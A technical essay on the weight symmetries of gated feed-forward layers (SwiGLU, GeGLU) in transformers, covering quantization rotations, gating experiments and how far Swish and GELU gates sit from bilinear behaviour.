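The even part of Swish or GELU determines the gate rows, though sometimes only weakly. The value projection passes through neither function, which is one reason to think its coordinates are arbitrary. Another is that each value row's scale and sign are free, because its down column can absorb any change to them. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) rely on this free sign when they compare the weight vectors of individual units, so they ignore the sign of the cosine between the gate row and the down column.

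However, the layer multiplies each value u_i·x by its own unit's gate output. Rotating Ux would make every gate output multiply a mixture of values that had different gates before, and the down matrix generally can't undo this. Which argument applies depends on how many units share a gate row.

### Units with a common gate row

Suppose that k units have the same gate row g. Collect their value rows in a matrix U_g with k rows and their down columns in a matrix D_g with k columns. Together, these units contribute

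φ(g·x) D_g U_g x.

When k hidden units share a gate row g, their combined output is φ(g·x)D_gU_gx, where U_g contains their value rows and D_g contains their down columns. Replacing U_g with MU_g and D_g with D_gM⁻¹ leaves this output unchanged for any invertible k×k matrix M. With two units, for example, the sum and difference of the value rows give the same output as the original rows if the new down columns are (d₁ + d₂)/2 and (d₁ − d₂)/2. Within such a group, the value projection is therefore a linear hidden layer whose coordinates are arbitrary.

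The power-series argument of the previous section assumed that all gate rows differ, but it also works when several units share a gate row. The matrix W_g is then the difference between the two layers' products D_gU_g, and the argument shows that this difference is zero. For generic weights, the function therefore determines each gate row and its product D_gU_g, but not how the product splits into value rows and down columns. When all gate rows differ, k = 1 and M is a single nonzero number, so only the scale and sign of each value row remain free.

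A trained layer would have exact duplicates among its gate rows only by coincidence. But two gate rows can be similar, or produce similar gate outputs on most inputs, so it helps to know how much rotating the values they gate would change the layer's output.

### Rotating two values behind different gates

Take two units whose gate outputs on some input are a and b. Rotate their values through an angle θ, apply the gates, and rotate back before the down projection. If R is the rotation and A is the diagonal matrix with entries a and b, this procedure replaces A with R⁻¹AR. The difference is

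R⁻¹AR − A = R⁻¹(AR − RA).

The diagonal entries of AR and RA agree, and both off-diagonal entries of AR − RA equal (b − a) sin θ. This matrix therefore swaps the two values and multiplies them by (b − a) sin θ. Neither the swap nor R⁻¹ changes a vector's length, so the gated pair changes by exactly

|a − b| · |sin θ|

times the length of the value pair, whatever the values are.

Gate pre-activations of 1 and −1 give Swish outputs a = 0.731 and b = −0.269, so |a − b| = 1.0. For the values (1, 0), a rotation of 45° moves the gated pair from (0.731, 0) to (0.231, −0.500), a distance of 0.71. With pre-activations of 1 and 0.9, the Swish outputs are 0.731 and 0.640, so |a − b| is about 0.09. The same rotation moves the gated pair to (0.686, −0.046), a distance of 0.06.

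This algebra holds for any two numbers a and b, whether they are outputs of Swish or the gate outputs z/2 of a bilinear layer. The table compares |a − b| for the two gates.

| Gate pre-activations | Swish | Straight line z/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.038 | 0.500 |
| −1 and −1.6 | 0.0002 | 0.300 |
| −4 and −5 | 0.038 | 0.500 |

The rotation also changes the output of a bilinear layer with its gate held fixed, so the product ties the value projection to a basis even without Swish. Swish affects only the size of the change. When both gate pre-activations are clearly positive, Swish is steeper than z/2, and the rotation changes the output more than it would with a z/2 gate. When both are negative, Swish is nearly flat, and the rotation changes the output less. The change is almost zero for pre-activations of −1 and −1.6, which lie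 on either side of the minimum of Swish and give nearly the same gate value.

For a whole layer, a matrix M commutes with the gating only if M_ij(a_i − a_j) = 0 for every pair of units, where a_i is the gate output of unit i. M can therefore mix two units only if their gate outputs agree on every input. For Swish, GELU and a linear gate, this requires the two units to have equal rows in the gate matrix.

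Relative to the size of the output, this constraint does not weaken when pre-activations are small. At pre-activations of 0.001 and −0.001, where the gate function's even part is almost negligible, the gate outputs are about 0.0005 and −0.0005, so they differ by twice the magnitude of either. The value rows can therefore be tightly constrained to match their gates even in a layer whose gate rows are barely determined.

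The value projection has no privileged basis of its own, but it gets one from the gate through the elementwise product. In the bilinear pair that computes x₁² + x₂², rotating the gate rows and value rows together leaves the output unchanged. Swish or GELU applies only to the gate, but it prevents this rotation by fixing the gate rows, and the product pairs each value coordinate with a gate coordinate.

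### Which rotations can engineers merge into the weights?

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in few bits, often four, is a practical reason to rotate hidden vectors. As Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a group of numbers usually shares one scale, which has to accommodate the largest of them, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Multiplying by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, spreads the outlier out. With the right scaling, the 4×4 version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The next weight matrix can always absorb the inverse rotation, but the model must compute the rotation itself for every token unless the weights before it can absorb it too.

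Attention layers allow such a merge. Each attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors from different positions. One attention weight multiplies a whole value vector, so the vector's coordinates behave like units that share a gate row. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) merges a Hadamard rotation into each head's value matrix and its inverse into the head's output matrix. Different heads have different attention weights, so *QuaRot* mixes coordinates across heads with a further rotation that the model computes at run time.

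The feed-forward layer also needs a rotation at run time. The model computes φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux, applies a Hadamard rotation to the result, and then multiplies by a down matrix that already contains the inverse rotation. For the 11,008 hidden values of LLaMA-2-7B, this Hadamard rotation takes about 2 million operations per token and layer, whereas a dense rotation of that size would take 121 million.

Rotating the input to the down projection is worth the extra work because that input has severe outliers. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports values above 1,500 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. A Hadamard rotation reduced the maximum to about 15 and cut the mean squared error of 4-bit quantization at that transformer block's output from 54.63 to 7.88. Much of the remaining error came from a few unusual tokens, which a change of coordinates can't remove. Confining these tokens to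 a fixed prefix reduced the error to 0.04.

Later methods keep the same division between attention and feed-forward layers:

- Van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *FPTQuant*, merge an arbitrary invertible matrix into the value and output weights of each attention head. In the feed-forward layer, they merge only one scale factor per unit, into U and D, and leave the Hadamard rotation to run time.
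- *SliderQuant* (2026) describes the Hadamard transformation before the down projection as "non-absorbable".
- *PrismQuant* (2026) splits its transformation into parts. It merges a reordering of the units into both G and U, and some sign changes into U alone, because Swish does not commute with a change of sign. A block-wise Hadamard rotation and a low-rank correction remain for run time.

Outside quantization, *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies one matrix to the hidden side of G, U and D in LLaMA models. Its derivation works when that matrix is a permutation, because a general rotation commutes with neither Swish nor the elementwise product.

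The value matrices in an attention layer of Llama-3-8B leave more numbers free than a feed-forward layer does. According to Jokar, the model has a width of 4096, 32 query heads and 8 heads for keys and values, which makes each head 128 wide. The eight value matrices in each attention layer can therefore absorb 8 · 128² = 131,072 freely chosen numbers. A feed-forward layer allows only one free scale per hidden unit, or 14,336 in total.

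The developers of these methods had a strong incentive to merge the feed-forward rotation, yet they still compute it at run time. This suggests, but does not prove, that it cannot be merged. The product alone would block the same rotation in a bilinear layer, so the obstacle is not evidence that Swish plays a special role. Only *PrismQuant*'s treatment of signs depends on Swish, because in a bilinear layer the sign changes could go into G instead.

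### How value rows relate to the rest of the unit

If training used the value coordinates only as an arbitrary frame, a unit's value row would have no particular relation to its gate row and down column. Gerstner and Schütze measured these relations in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families by computing the cosines between each hidden unit's gate row, value row and down column. They counted two vectors as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which is far beyond chance. Llama-3.2-3B has vectors with 3,072 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

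The cosines between gate and value rows cluster around zero, so most units multiply the input's projections onto two nearly orthogonal directions. The value row and the down column are more closely related. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units have a down column similar to their gate row or value row, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches one half. More than 80% of these units are of a type Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment, in which the down column points roughly the same way as the value row but not along the gate row. When the gate output is positive, such a unit measures how strongly a direction is present in the residual stream and adds more of a similar direction. In all 12 models, the median cosine between value row and down column is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers, where units tend to weaken the directions they detect.

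The spread of alignments across units is good evidence that trained models use individual value rows together with their own gates and down columns. The average alignment alone does not show that the value coordinates are special. Mixing the value rows with M and the down columns with M⁻¹ leaves the sum of u_i·d_i over all units unchanged, so a layer with arbitrary value coordinates could have the same average. But a random rotation would pull the individual products towards that average, and the measured values are widely spread. Almost every layer has many outliers in all three cosines. One unit in OLMo-7B has a cosine of −0.72 between its gate row and value row, a match that would disappear if the value rows were rotated among thousands of units.

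Two rows can also be closely related when their cosine is near zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze observed units whose gate row and value row are roughly perpendicular but respond to the same concept, which they call double checking. One unit in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both rows indicate that the model is already inclined to predict it. Requiring two positive readings makes the unit more selective. In the two-dimensional example, both readings are positive in a quarter of the plane, while a given reading is positive in half of it. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from the last few layers and expected them to be interpretable, so the examples do not show how common double checking is.

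### Is the gate a switch?

If the gate acted as a switch that lets a value through or blocks it, as people often describe it, its output would be a good guide to which units matter for a given token. Yin and Li (2026) tested this in *SGA-Sparse* by keeping a fixed number of units per token, chosen by the size of either the gate output |φ(g_i·x)| or the value |u_i·x|, and setting the rest to zero.

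When 85% of the units were removed from LLaMA-3.2-3B with its original weights, selecting units by value gave an average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks 9.8 percentage points higher than selecting them by gate output. Each hidden activation is the product of the gate output and the value, so a unit with a small gate output can still contribute a lot if its value is large. In ordinary trained models, the gate is therefore better described as a variable multiplier than as a switch. Its output can even be slightly negative, which reverses the sign of the value, and Gerstner and Schütze found a unit in which this reversal seems to matter.

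The size of the advantage is hard to interpret, however, because the scale of a value row is arbitrary. If half of the value rows were multiplied by 1,000 and their down columns divided by 1,000, the model would compute the same function and selection by gate output would not change, but selection by value would pick almost only those units. The 9.8 points therefore depend on how training scaled the value rows as well as on what the layer computes. Multiplying |u_i·x| by the length of the down column before ranking would remove this dependence.

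Yin and Li also found that the order reverses when the model trains with the selection in place. With 75% of the units removed, selection by gate output started 12.9 points behind selection by value and caught up completely. At 85%, it took the lead after about 2.5 billion training tokens and was 1.5 points ahead after 10 billion. In Qwen-3.5-4B, it led by 1.3 points at 85% after 10 billion tokens. Training can evidently turn the gate into something close to a switch. Yin and Li suspect that Swish suits this role because it has a lower bound, while value rows would have to both rank the units and carry the magnitudes, but they did not test this separately.

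### Nonlinearities on the value side

Adding a nonlinearity to the value projection would give it a basis of its own, but a layer can perform well without that nonlinearity. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced feed-forward layers with large pools of linear units. A separate gating network selects a few units for each token and multiplies each one by its own weight. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a nonlinearity to the units made predictions worse, raising test perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. The linear units still have definite coordinates relative to the gating network because it multiplies different units by different weights, as the gate in SwiGLU does with value rows.

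The TurboSparse models of 2024 use a gate called dReLU, which applies ReLU to both projections:

y = D(ReLU(Gx) ⊙ ReLU(Ux)).

dReLU applies a ReLU to both projections to make more hidden values exactly zero. If the two projections were independent and each was negative half the time, three quarters of the hidden values would be zero. The second ReLU also fixes the value coordinates, just as the ReLU in an ordinary feed-forward layer fixes the hidden ones. Even when units share a gate row, their value rows can no longer be mixed without changing the function, and the only freedom left in each value row is a positive scale factor. However, dReLU treats the two projections alike, so swapping a unit's gate row and value row leaves the function unchanged, as in a bilinear layer.

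OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a milder nonlinearity on the value side. Their published code limits the value to the range from −7 to 7 and then adds 1, so the factor that multiplies the gate output lies between −6 and 8. Neither rescaling nor changing the sign preserves this interval, so the limit fixes both the scale and the sign of the value row for any unit whose value can reach both ends of the range. It also prevents units with a common gate row from mixing their values freely, but only through inputs that push some value past 7 in size. On all other inputs, the value side is still linear, and the limit does not distinguish its coordinates from rotated ones.

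## How strongly does the gate fix the basis at a given pre-activation range?

The even part, e(z), fixes the gate rows only weakly where it is small compared with the linear part, z/2. The ratio of e(z) to |z|/2 is therefore a natural first measure of how far a unit is from bilinear. This ratio is tanh(|z|/2) for Swish and erf(|z|/√2) for GELU.

| Size of z | Swish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
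| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The GELU column contains the familiar figures of 68% and 95% because erf(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within |z| of zero.

Near zero, the even part of the gate is approximately z²/4 for Swish and z²/√(2π), or about 0.40z², for GELU, so its size relative to the linear part grows in proportion to |z|. Far from zero, the even part approaches |z|/2, so adding it doubles the linear part when z is positive and cancels it when z is negative, as in a ReLU gate.

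When pre-activations are small, the length of a gate row is harder to determine than its direction. In the even-gated piece, only the z⁴ and higher terms distinguish a longer gate row from a larger down column. At |z| = 0.5, the z⁴ term is 2% of the z² term for Swish and 4% for GELU.

Shi and Fu ran into this problem when they extracted the weights of gated layers from their outputs. They solved it by comparing very small inputs with very large ones. For the large inputs, the even part is close to |z|/2 and grows in proportion to the length of the gate row. For Qwen3-0.6B, each input coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.04 in the small inputs and 30 in the large ones. Using 64-bit arithmetic and a subset of the input coordinates, they recovered the sign of every gate row in six layers and the lengths with a median error of at most 0.2%.

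Lower precision made the recovery much worse. For one layer, Shi and Fu computed everything in 64 bits and rounded only the output. The recovered layer's median error was 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with 16-bit outputs and 8.0% with bfloat16 outputs. When the layer also ran in bfloat16, most recovered gate rows were nearly parallel to the originals, but the worst match had a cosine of only 0.05. These experiments used random inputs at scales that suited the extraction. They show that the gate rows can be recovered from a wide range of inputs, but that range may be much wider than the one that occurs when a model processes text.

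### One dial from bilinear to ReLU

The parameter β in Swish and the length of the gate row have the same effect on the shape of the gate, since

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz) = (1/β) · Swish₁(βz).

A unit with Swish parameter β, gate row g and down column d computes the same function as a unit with ordinary Swish (β = 1), gate row βg and down column d/β. How far the unit is from bilinear therefore depends only on β times the size of its pre-activations. The unit is nearly bilinear when this product is near zero, and its gate is nearly a ReLU when the product is large. For example, a unit with β = 0.5 and pre-activations around 4 is as far from bilinear as one with β = 2 and pre-activations around 1.

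Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, made β trainable in an image classifier and found trained values between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. These values don't show how close the units are to linear unless the lengths of the incoming weights are also known. They also warned that batch normalisation, which standardises pre-activations during training, should keep its trainable scale when used with Swish. Some libraries switch this scale off because the next layer can absorb it after a ReLU, but the next layer can't absorb it after Swish, for the same reason that the down column can't absorb the length of a gate row.

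GELU can be adjusted in the same way as Swish. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, point out that if the standard normal distribution in its definition is replaced with a narrower one, GELU approaches ReLU as the width goes to zero. They also approximate GELU by Swish with β = 1.702. Ramachandran and colleagues put the closest match at β = 1.4, and matching the z² terms at zero gives β = 1.6, so the exact value depends on where the two curves should agree. With β = 1.702, the curves differ by at most about 0.02. A Swish gate with pre-activations of spread 1.7s therefore behaves much like a GELU gate with spread s, and Swish units need pre-activations about 1.7 times as large to be equally far from bilinear.

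In the ReLU limit, a hidden unit's gate row is distinguishable only at the boundary where the unit's gate pre-activation changes sign. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) treats gated layers as piecewise quadratic functions, in contrast to the piecewise linear functions of ordinary ReLU layers. Within a region where no gate pre-activation changes sign, a layer with ReLU gates is exactly a bilinear layer made of the active units. If every input lies on the positive side of a unit's boundary, that unit is bilinear in practice, however large its pre-activations are.

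### Dividing the gate output into three parts

A unit meets a whole range of pre-activations, so a ratio at one value of z is not enough. Suppose that z is normally distributed with mean 0 and spread s, and look for the gate a + bz that comes closest to φ(z) in mean square. The two terms of this gate have simple effects on the layer:

- With a constant gate a, the unit contributes a·d(u·x), which is linear in x. All such units together amount to a single matrix.
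- With the gate bz, the unit is bilinear.

The remainder is the only part of the gate φ(z) that a linear map and a bilinear layer cannot reproduce.

The standard tool for this fit is the Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. As *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes, cutting the expansion off at a given degree leaves the best approximation of that degree in mean square. For Swish and GELU with mean 0, the multiple of z is exactly z/2, because the even part is uncorrelated with z. The constant is the average gate output E[φ]. Since the three parts are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up:

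E[φ²] = E[φ]² + s²/4 + remainder.

If the value u·x is independent of the gate pre-activation z, multiplying φ(z) by u·x scales all three parts equally, so the same shares apply to the hidden value φ(z)(u·x).

For GELU, both averages have closed forms:

E[φ] = s²/√(2π(1 + s²)),

E[φ²] = s²(1/4 + arcsin(s²/(1 + s²))/(2π)) + s⁴/(π(1 + s²)√(1 + 2s²)).

The second formula follows from a result on infinitely wide networks in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues, 2020). The result concerns how large the initial weights must be for a layer to preserve the average squared length of its input. A factor of √2 achieves this for ReLU with any input, but GELU needs a different factor for each input length because its shape depends on the size of its pre-activations.

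The percentages in the next two tables are original calculations for idealised units, not measurements of trained models. The GELU figures come from the formulas above and the Swish figures from numerical integration. Each cell lists the constant, bilinear and remainder shares of the gate output's mean square.

| Spread s | GELU: constant / bilinear / remainder (%) | Swish: constant / bilinear / remainder (%) |
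|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 / 90.2 / 6.4 | 1.5 / 95.7 / 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 / 74.8 / 15.6 | 4.8 / 86.5 / 8.7 |
| 1 | 18.7 / 58.8 / 22.5 | 12.0 / 70.3 / 17.7 |
| 2 | 26.4 / 51.8 / 21.8 | 20.9 / 56.9 / 22.2 |
| 4 | 30.1 / 50.3 / 19.6 | 27.4 / 51.5 / 21.1 |
| ReLU limit | 31.8 / 50.0 / 18.2 | 31.8 / 50.0 / 18.2 |

*Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) lists 0.31308 as the squared norm of Swish under a standard normal distribution. This equals the variance used for the table's Swish row at s = 1, which is the mean square of 0.356 minus the squared mean.

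For a small spread s, the remainder share is about 4s²/π for GELU and s²/2 for Swish, so halving the spread cuts the share to a quarter. At s = 0.1, the share is 1.2% for GELU and 0.5% for Swish. A SwiGLU layer whose pre-activations stayed that small would be bilinear for most purposes.

The share does not keep growing with the spread. For GELU, it peaks at about 23% near s = 1.25 and then falls to 18.2%, so for a unit with mean 0, a straight line reproduces at least 77% of the gate's mean square at any spread. The even part grows to half of the mean square, but the share falls because the even part changes shape from z² to |z|, which is closer to a constant. Under a normal distribution, the constant part makes up a third of the mean square of z² and 64% of that of |z|.

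Whether a gate is closer to ReLU or to a straight line depends on the spread s of its pre-activations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives 0.127 as the root-mean-square distance between GELU and ReLU for a standard normal input (s = 1). GELU's distance from the nearest straight line at that spread is 0.309, so it is much closer to ReLU. At s = 0.25, GELU is closer to the line, with distances of 0.088 from ReLU and 0.033 from the line. The two distances are almost equal at s = 0.5, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.85 for Swish.

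*Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly uses the weight of the linear Hermite term to measure how nonlinear an activation function is. It subtracts the constant first because it studies ordinary layers, where a constant only shifts the output. In a gated layer, the constant multiplies the value, so it is part of the computation.

The constant part also partly constrains the units. In the two-unit example that computes x₁² + x₂², a constant gate output a adds a(x₁ + x₂) times the shared down column, and rotating the units changes this term. But the term depends only on the sum of the value rows, and a separate linear map could compensate for the change. With such a map, only the remainder distinguishes the original units from the rotated pair.

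### The mean matters more than the spread

We have so far assumed that each gate pre-activation has zero mean over inputs. The mean can be nonzero even in a layer without biases, because the input vectors can have a nonzero mean. In a trained image network with Swish, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large percentage of pre-activations lay between −5 and 0.

For a unit with mean μ and spread s, the best straight line has slope E[φ′], the average slope of the gate, and the remainder is the variance of φ(z) minus s²E[φ′]². For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that z is positive. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) gives formulas for the average output and average slope of ReLU and GELU at any mean and spread. The table uses these formulas for units of spread 1, with numerical integration for the mean square of GELU.

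| Mean of z | ReLU: mean square of gate output | ReLU: remainder share | GELU: remainder share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.006 | 90% | 67% |
| −1 | 0.075 | 57% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.925 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4.994 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The ReLU shares hold for any spread if the mean is measured in standard deviations. Moving the mean by one standard deviation changes the remainder share far more than quadrupling the spread does. A unit that is usually on is almost bilinear, but a bilinear unit can reproduce almost none of the output of a unit that is usually off. For example, if z is positive on 2% of inputs, a ReLU gate outputs zero on the other 98%, and a straight line cannot match both the flat part of the ReLU and the sloped part.

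The remainder's share rises at negative means because the gate output shrinks faster than the remainder. The remainder itself is the same at means of −1 and 1, because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), and its value there, 0.043, is less than the 0.091 at mean 0. A layer's share therefore depends on how its units are combined. For example, a layer with ReLU gates might have half its units at mean 0 and half at mean −2, with equal spreads, value sizes and down-column lengths. The average share over units, which describes the typical unit, is 54%. Because the units at mean −2 contribute so little output, dividing the sum of the remainders by the total mean square gives only 19%, which is closer to describing the layer's output.

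A negative mean has the opposite effect when the spread is small, because GELU is fairly flat around its minimum at −0.75. With mean −1 and spread 0.25, its output stays close to −0.15, and the constant part makes up about 98% of the mean square. The remainder share is below 1%, so the unit acts almost as a linear map with a small negative factor. The high shares in the table therefore apply only to units whose pre-activations at least sometimes reach the bend.

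### Approximating the whole layer by a polynomial

The three-way split approximates one gate at a time and assumes that values are independent of gates. Belrose and Rigg use a more general method to approximate the output of a whole layer as a function of its input x. They model x as normally distributed with a given mean and covariance matrix, then find the polynomial of a chosen degree with the smallest mean squared error. The degree-one fit is an ordinary linear regression of the layer's output on its input, except that the averages come from formulas instead of data. The degree-two fit adds every product x_a x_b to the regression inputs.

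In a gated layer, the regression needs averages such as E[φ(z)·v·x_j], where v = u·x is the value and x_j is one entry of the input. Because z, v and x_j are jointly normal, Belrose and Rigg can write v and x_j each as a linear function of z plus a part that is independent of z. After multiplying out, only averages of the form E[φ(z)z^k] remain. Each is an integral over z alone, which has a closed form for ReLU and GELU and can be computed accurately by numerical methods for other functions. The method accounts exactly for correlation between gates and values, as long as the inputs are normal.

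For a gated layer with independent gates and values of mean 0, replacing each gate with its best straight-line fit gives the layer's best quadratic approximation. This approximation has the form of a bilinear layer's output plus a linear map and a constant. One can analyze it using eigenvectors, as Pearce and colleagues do for bilinear layers.

Belrose and Rigg report that quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The inputs were samples from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the digit images. This figure does not apply to SwiGLU or GeGLU, whose gates multiply a value. An ordinary unit has no value to multiply, so a quadratic approximation can replace ReLU(z) with a full quadratic in z. For a single ReLU unit whose pre-activation has mean 0, such a quadratic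 explains 97% of the variance, so the reported figure is unsurprising. In a gated unit, the value already supplies one factor of x, so a quadratic approximation can replace the gate only with a straight line. The comparable figure for a ReLU gate whose pre-activation has mean 0 is 82% of the mean square.

The approximation also takes a lot of computation. A digit image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, so the regression would need a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. An input of 4096 entries, as in LLaMA-2-7B, has 8.4 million such products. For the digit images, Belrose and Rigg avoided computing this matrix by starting from the solution for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and refining the coefficients by gradient descent on samples. They consider degree two the highest feasible for large networks and leave transformers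 to future work.

### Correlated values and rare inputs

Correlation between a unit's gate pre-activation and its value changes the remainder share only moderately. With a ReLU gate and both quantities normal with mean 0, the remainder share of the hidden value falls from 18.2% at zero correlation to 16.8% at a correlation of 0.5. It is 7.6% if the value is proportional to the gate pre-activation, as in the two-unit example. Gerstner and Schütze found that most gate and value rows are nearly perpendicular, which would suggest weak correlation if the input's entries varied independently and by equal amounts. The entries of real layer inputs don't vary this way, so perpendicular rows can still produce correlated gate pre-activations and values.

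Other kinds of dependence between a unit's value and its gate pre-activation z can change the result completely. If the value is zero whenever z is negative, a ReLU gate multiplies every nonzero value by z, so the unit is exactly bilinear on the inputs it receives. The remainder share calculated from the gate alone would still be 18%. If the values are instead largest when z is negative, the effect is like lowering the mean, and the true share is higher than the calculated one. One can avoid the assumption by recording z and the value on real text and fitting the line a + bz with each input weighted by the square of its value.

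The bigger difficulty is that a language model is trained to predict the next token, not to minimise mean square, and a small remainder can have a large effect on its loss. A unit with a ReLU gate and a mean pre-activation three standard deviations below zero is on for about one input in 740. The mean square of its gate output is 0.04% of that of a unit with mean 0 and the same spread. The best straight line for this gate is nearly zero everywhere, so the approximation effectively deletes the unit. The deletion would barely change the mean square over the whole layer, but if the unit detects a rare word and promotes the right continuation, the model loses that ability.

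A large remainder can also be harmless. Later layers may not use the output direction it affects, and further training may let other weights compensate for making the gate linear. Belrose and Rigg checked that the approximation of their digit classifier captured something the network uses by removing the image directions that mattered most to the linear approximation. Removing four directions reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, closely following that of the approximations. They did not run a comparable test on a language model, so for SwiGLU and GeGLU models the remainder share measures how far a gate is from bilinear but cannot predict how much the loss would rise if the gate were replaced.

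## Which part of the gate's curve do LLaMA-family and Gemma models use?

About 70% of the gate pre-activations in LLaMA-2 are negative, so most of them fall on the low, curved side of Swish. Their distance below zero is much less certain. None of the papers discussed here reports their mean and spread by layer for a LLaMA-family model, and none shows their distribution in a Gemma model. The best evidence is a few histograms and one detailed study of unusual units. Researchers have measured other quantities inside the layer far more often, but those are weaker evidence about the gate than they seem.

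### Gate input, gate output and product

Papers use "activation" for the gate pre-activation z, for the gate output φ(z), and for the product φ(z)(u_i·x) that enters the down projection. Only z directly shows where the unit sits on the curve. A negative gate output is ambiguous because, as z decreases from zero, Swish falls to a minimum of −0.278 at z = −1.28 and then rises towards zero. An output of −0.1, for instance, can come from a z of about −0.2 or about −3.5. The product is even more ambiguous, since either a small gate output or a small value u_i·x can make it small.

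*Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows histograms of z and Swish(z) for three layers of a pretrained LLaMA-2 model. About 70% of the values of z are negative. *Spike No More* (2023) notes that half of a layer's hidden values are negative before the activation function if the weights and inputs follow normal distributions. A freshly initialised layer is close to that case, so training has probably pushed LLaMA-2's values of z down.

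Since the layer has no biases, a negative mean has to come from the inputs, though a skewed distribution with mean zero can also be negative more than half the time. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in blocks 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, sampled on the web-text collection C4, the entries of the vectors that enter the feed-forward layer centre on zero and look roughly normal. This doesn't rule out a negative mean, because the result pools all coordinates, and individual coordinates can have means of either sign that cancel in the pool.

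Small input means are enough to make most of a gate's pre-activations negative. Suppose the input has 4096 entries with a root-mean-square size of 1, and each entry has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1. The mean vector then accounts for only 1% of the input's squared length. A gate row with a cosine of −0.08 to that vector has a mean pre-activation about half a standard deviation below zero. If its pre-activations are normally distributed, about 70% of them are negative. A random row would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so this alignment is slight but well beyond chance.

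At z = −1.28, near the minimum of Swish, the gate output is as large in magnitude as at z = 0.45. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that Swish effectively suppresses the 70% of units with negative pre-activations is therefore too strong for units near the minimum.

### Why the product says little about the gate

Most published measurements concern the product or something derived from it:

- Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, recorded percentiles of the product in a model of Ant Group's Ling family with 7.9 billion parameters, after 400 billion training tokens. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many small feed-forward networks. Most values lie in a central band, while the extremes reach far beyond it.
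- Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measured the length of the vector that each unit adds to the output, which is the size of the product times the length of the down column. They covered every layer of LLaMA-2-7B on a mixed corpus. Most of these lengths are small and a few are large, and the average grows with depth.
- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, plotted the product for representative layers of Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 tokens of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Its distribution resembles a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* describes the same shape in Llama-3-8B.

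A bilinear layer would also produce a sharp peak at zero, so the peak doesn't show that the gate shuts most units. If the gate pre-activation z and the value are independent normal variables with mean zero, their product has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 9, compared with 6 for Laplace and 3 for a normal distribution. The shape of the product is therefore not evidence that z reaches the bend.

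Zhang and colleagues also found that ignoring the 70% of units with the smallest output vectors lowered average benchmark performance by only about 1%. This 70% is not directly related to the 70% of pre-activations that are negative in Wu and colleagues' histograms, because the size of a unit's output vector also depends on its value and its down column.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the extreme products to the quadratic growth of SwiGLU, which they write as x·Swish(x). This form treats the gate and the value as one number, but in an actual layer they come from different rows, so a large gate output produces a large product only if the value is also large. Their replacement, PowLU, grows more slowly. In its two-projection form, with the setting they used, the gate output equals that of Swish at z = 1 and z = 4 but never exceeds about 5.3. A small model trained with this gate ended with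 a loss of 1.912, against 1.910 for SwiGLU, so a model seems able to do without the far end of the positive arm if it is trained without it.

### Estimating the spread from the weights

The weights give a rough value for the missing spread. Write n_j for an input entry after RMSNorm has divided it by the root-mean-square size, and γ_j for the trained gain that then multiplies it. The gate pre-activation is

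z = Σ_j g_ij γ_j n_j.

Now assume that the input is *isotropic*, meaning that its entries have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. The variance of z is then the sum of the squares of g_ij γ_j, so the spread is

s = ‖g_i ⊙ γ‖.

A hypothetical row of 4096 entries of size 0.02, with every gain equal to 1, has a spread of 0.02 · 64 = 1.28. The published code for early Gemma checkpoints multiplies by one plus the stored norm weight, so the gain in the formula is that sum.

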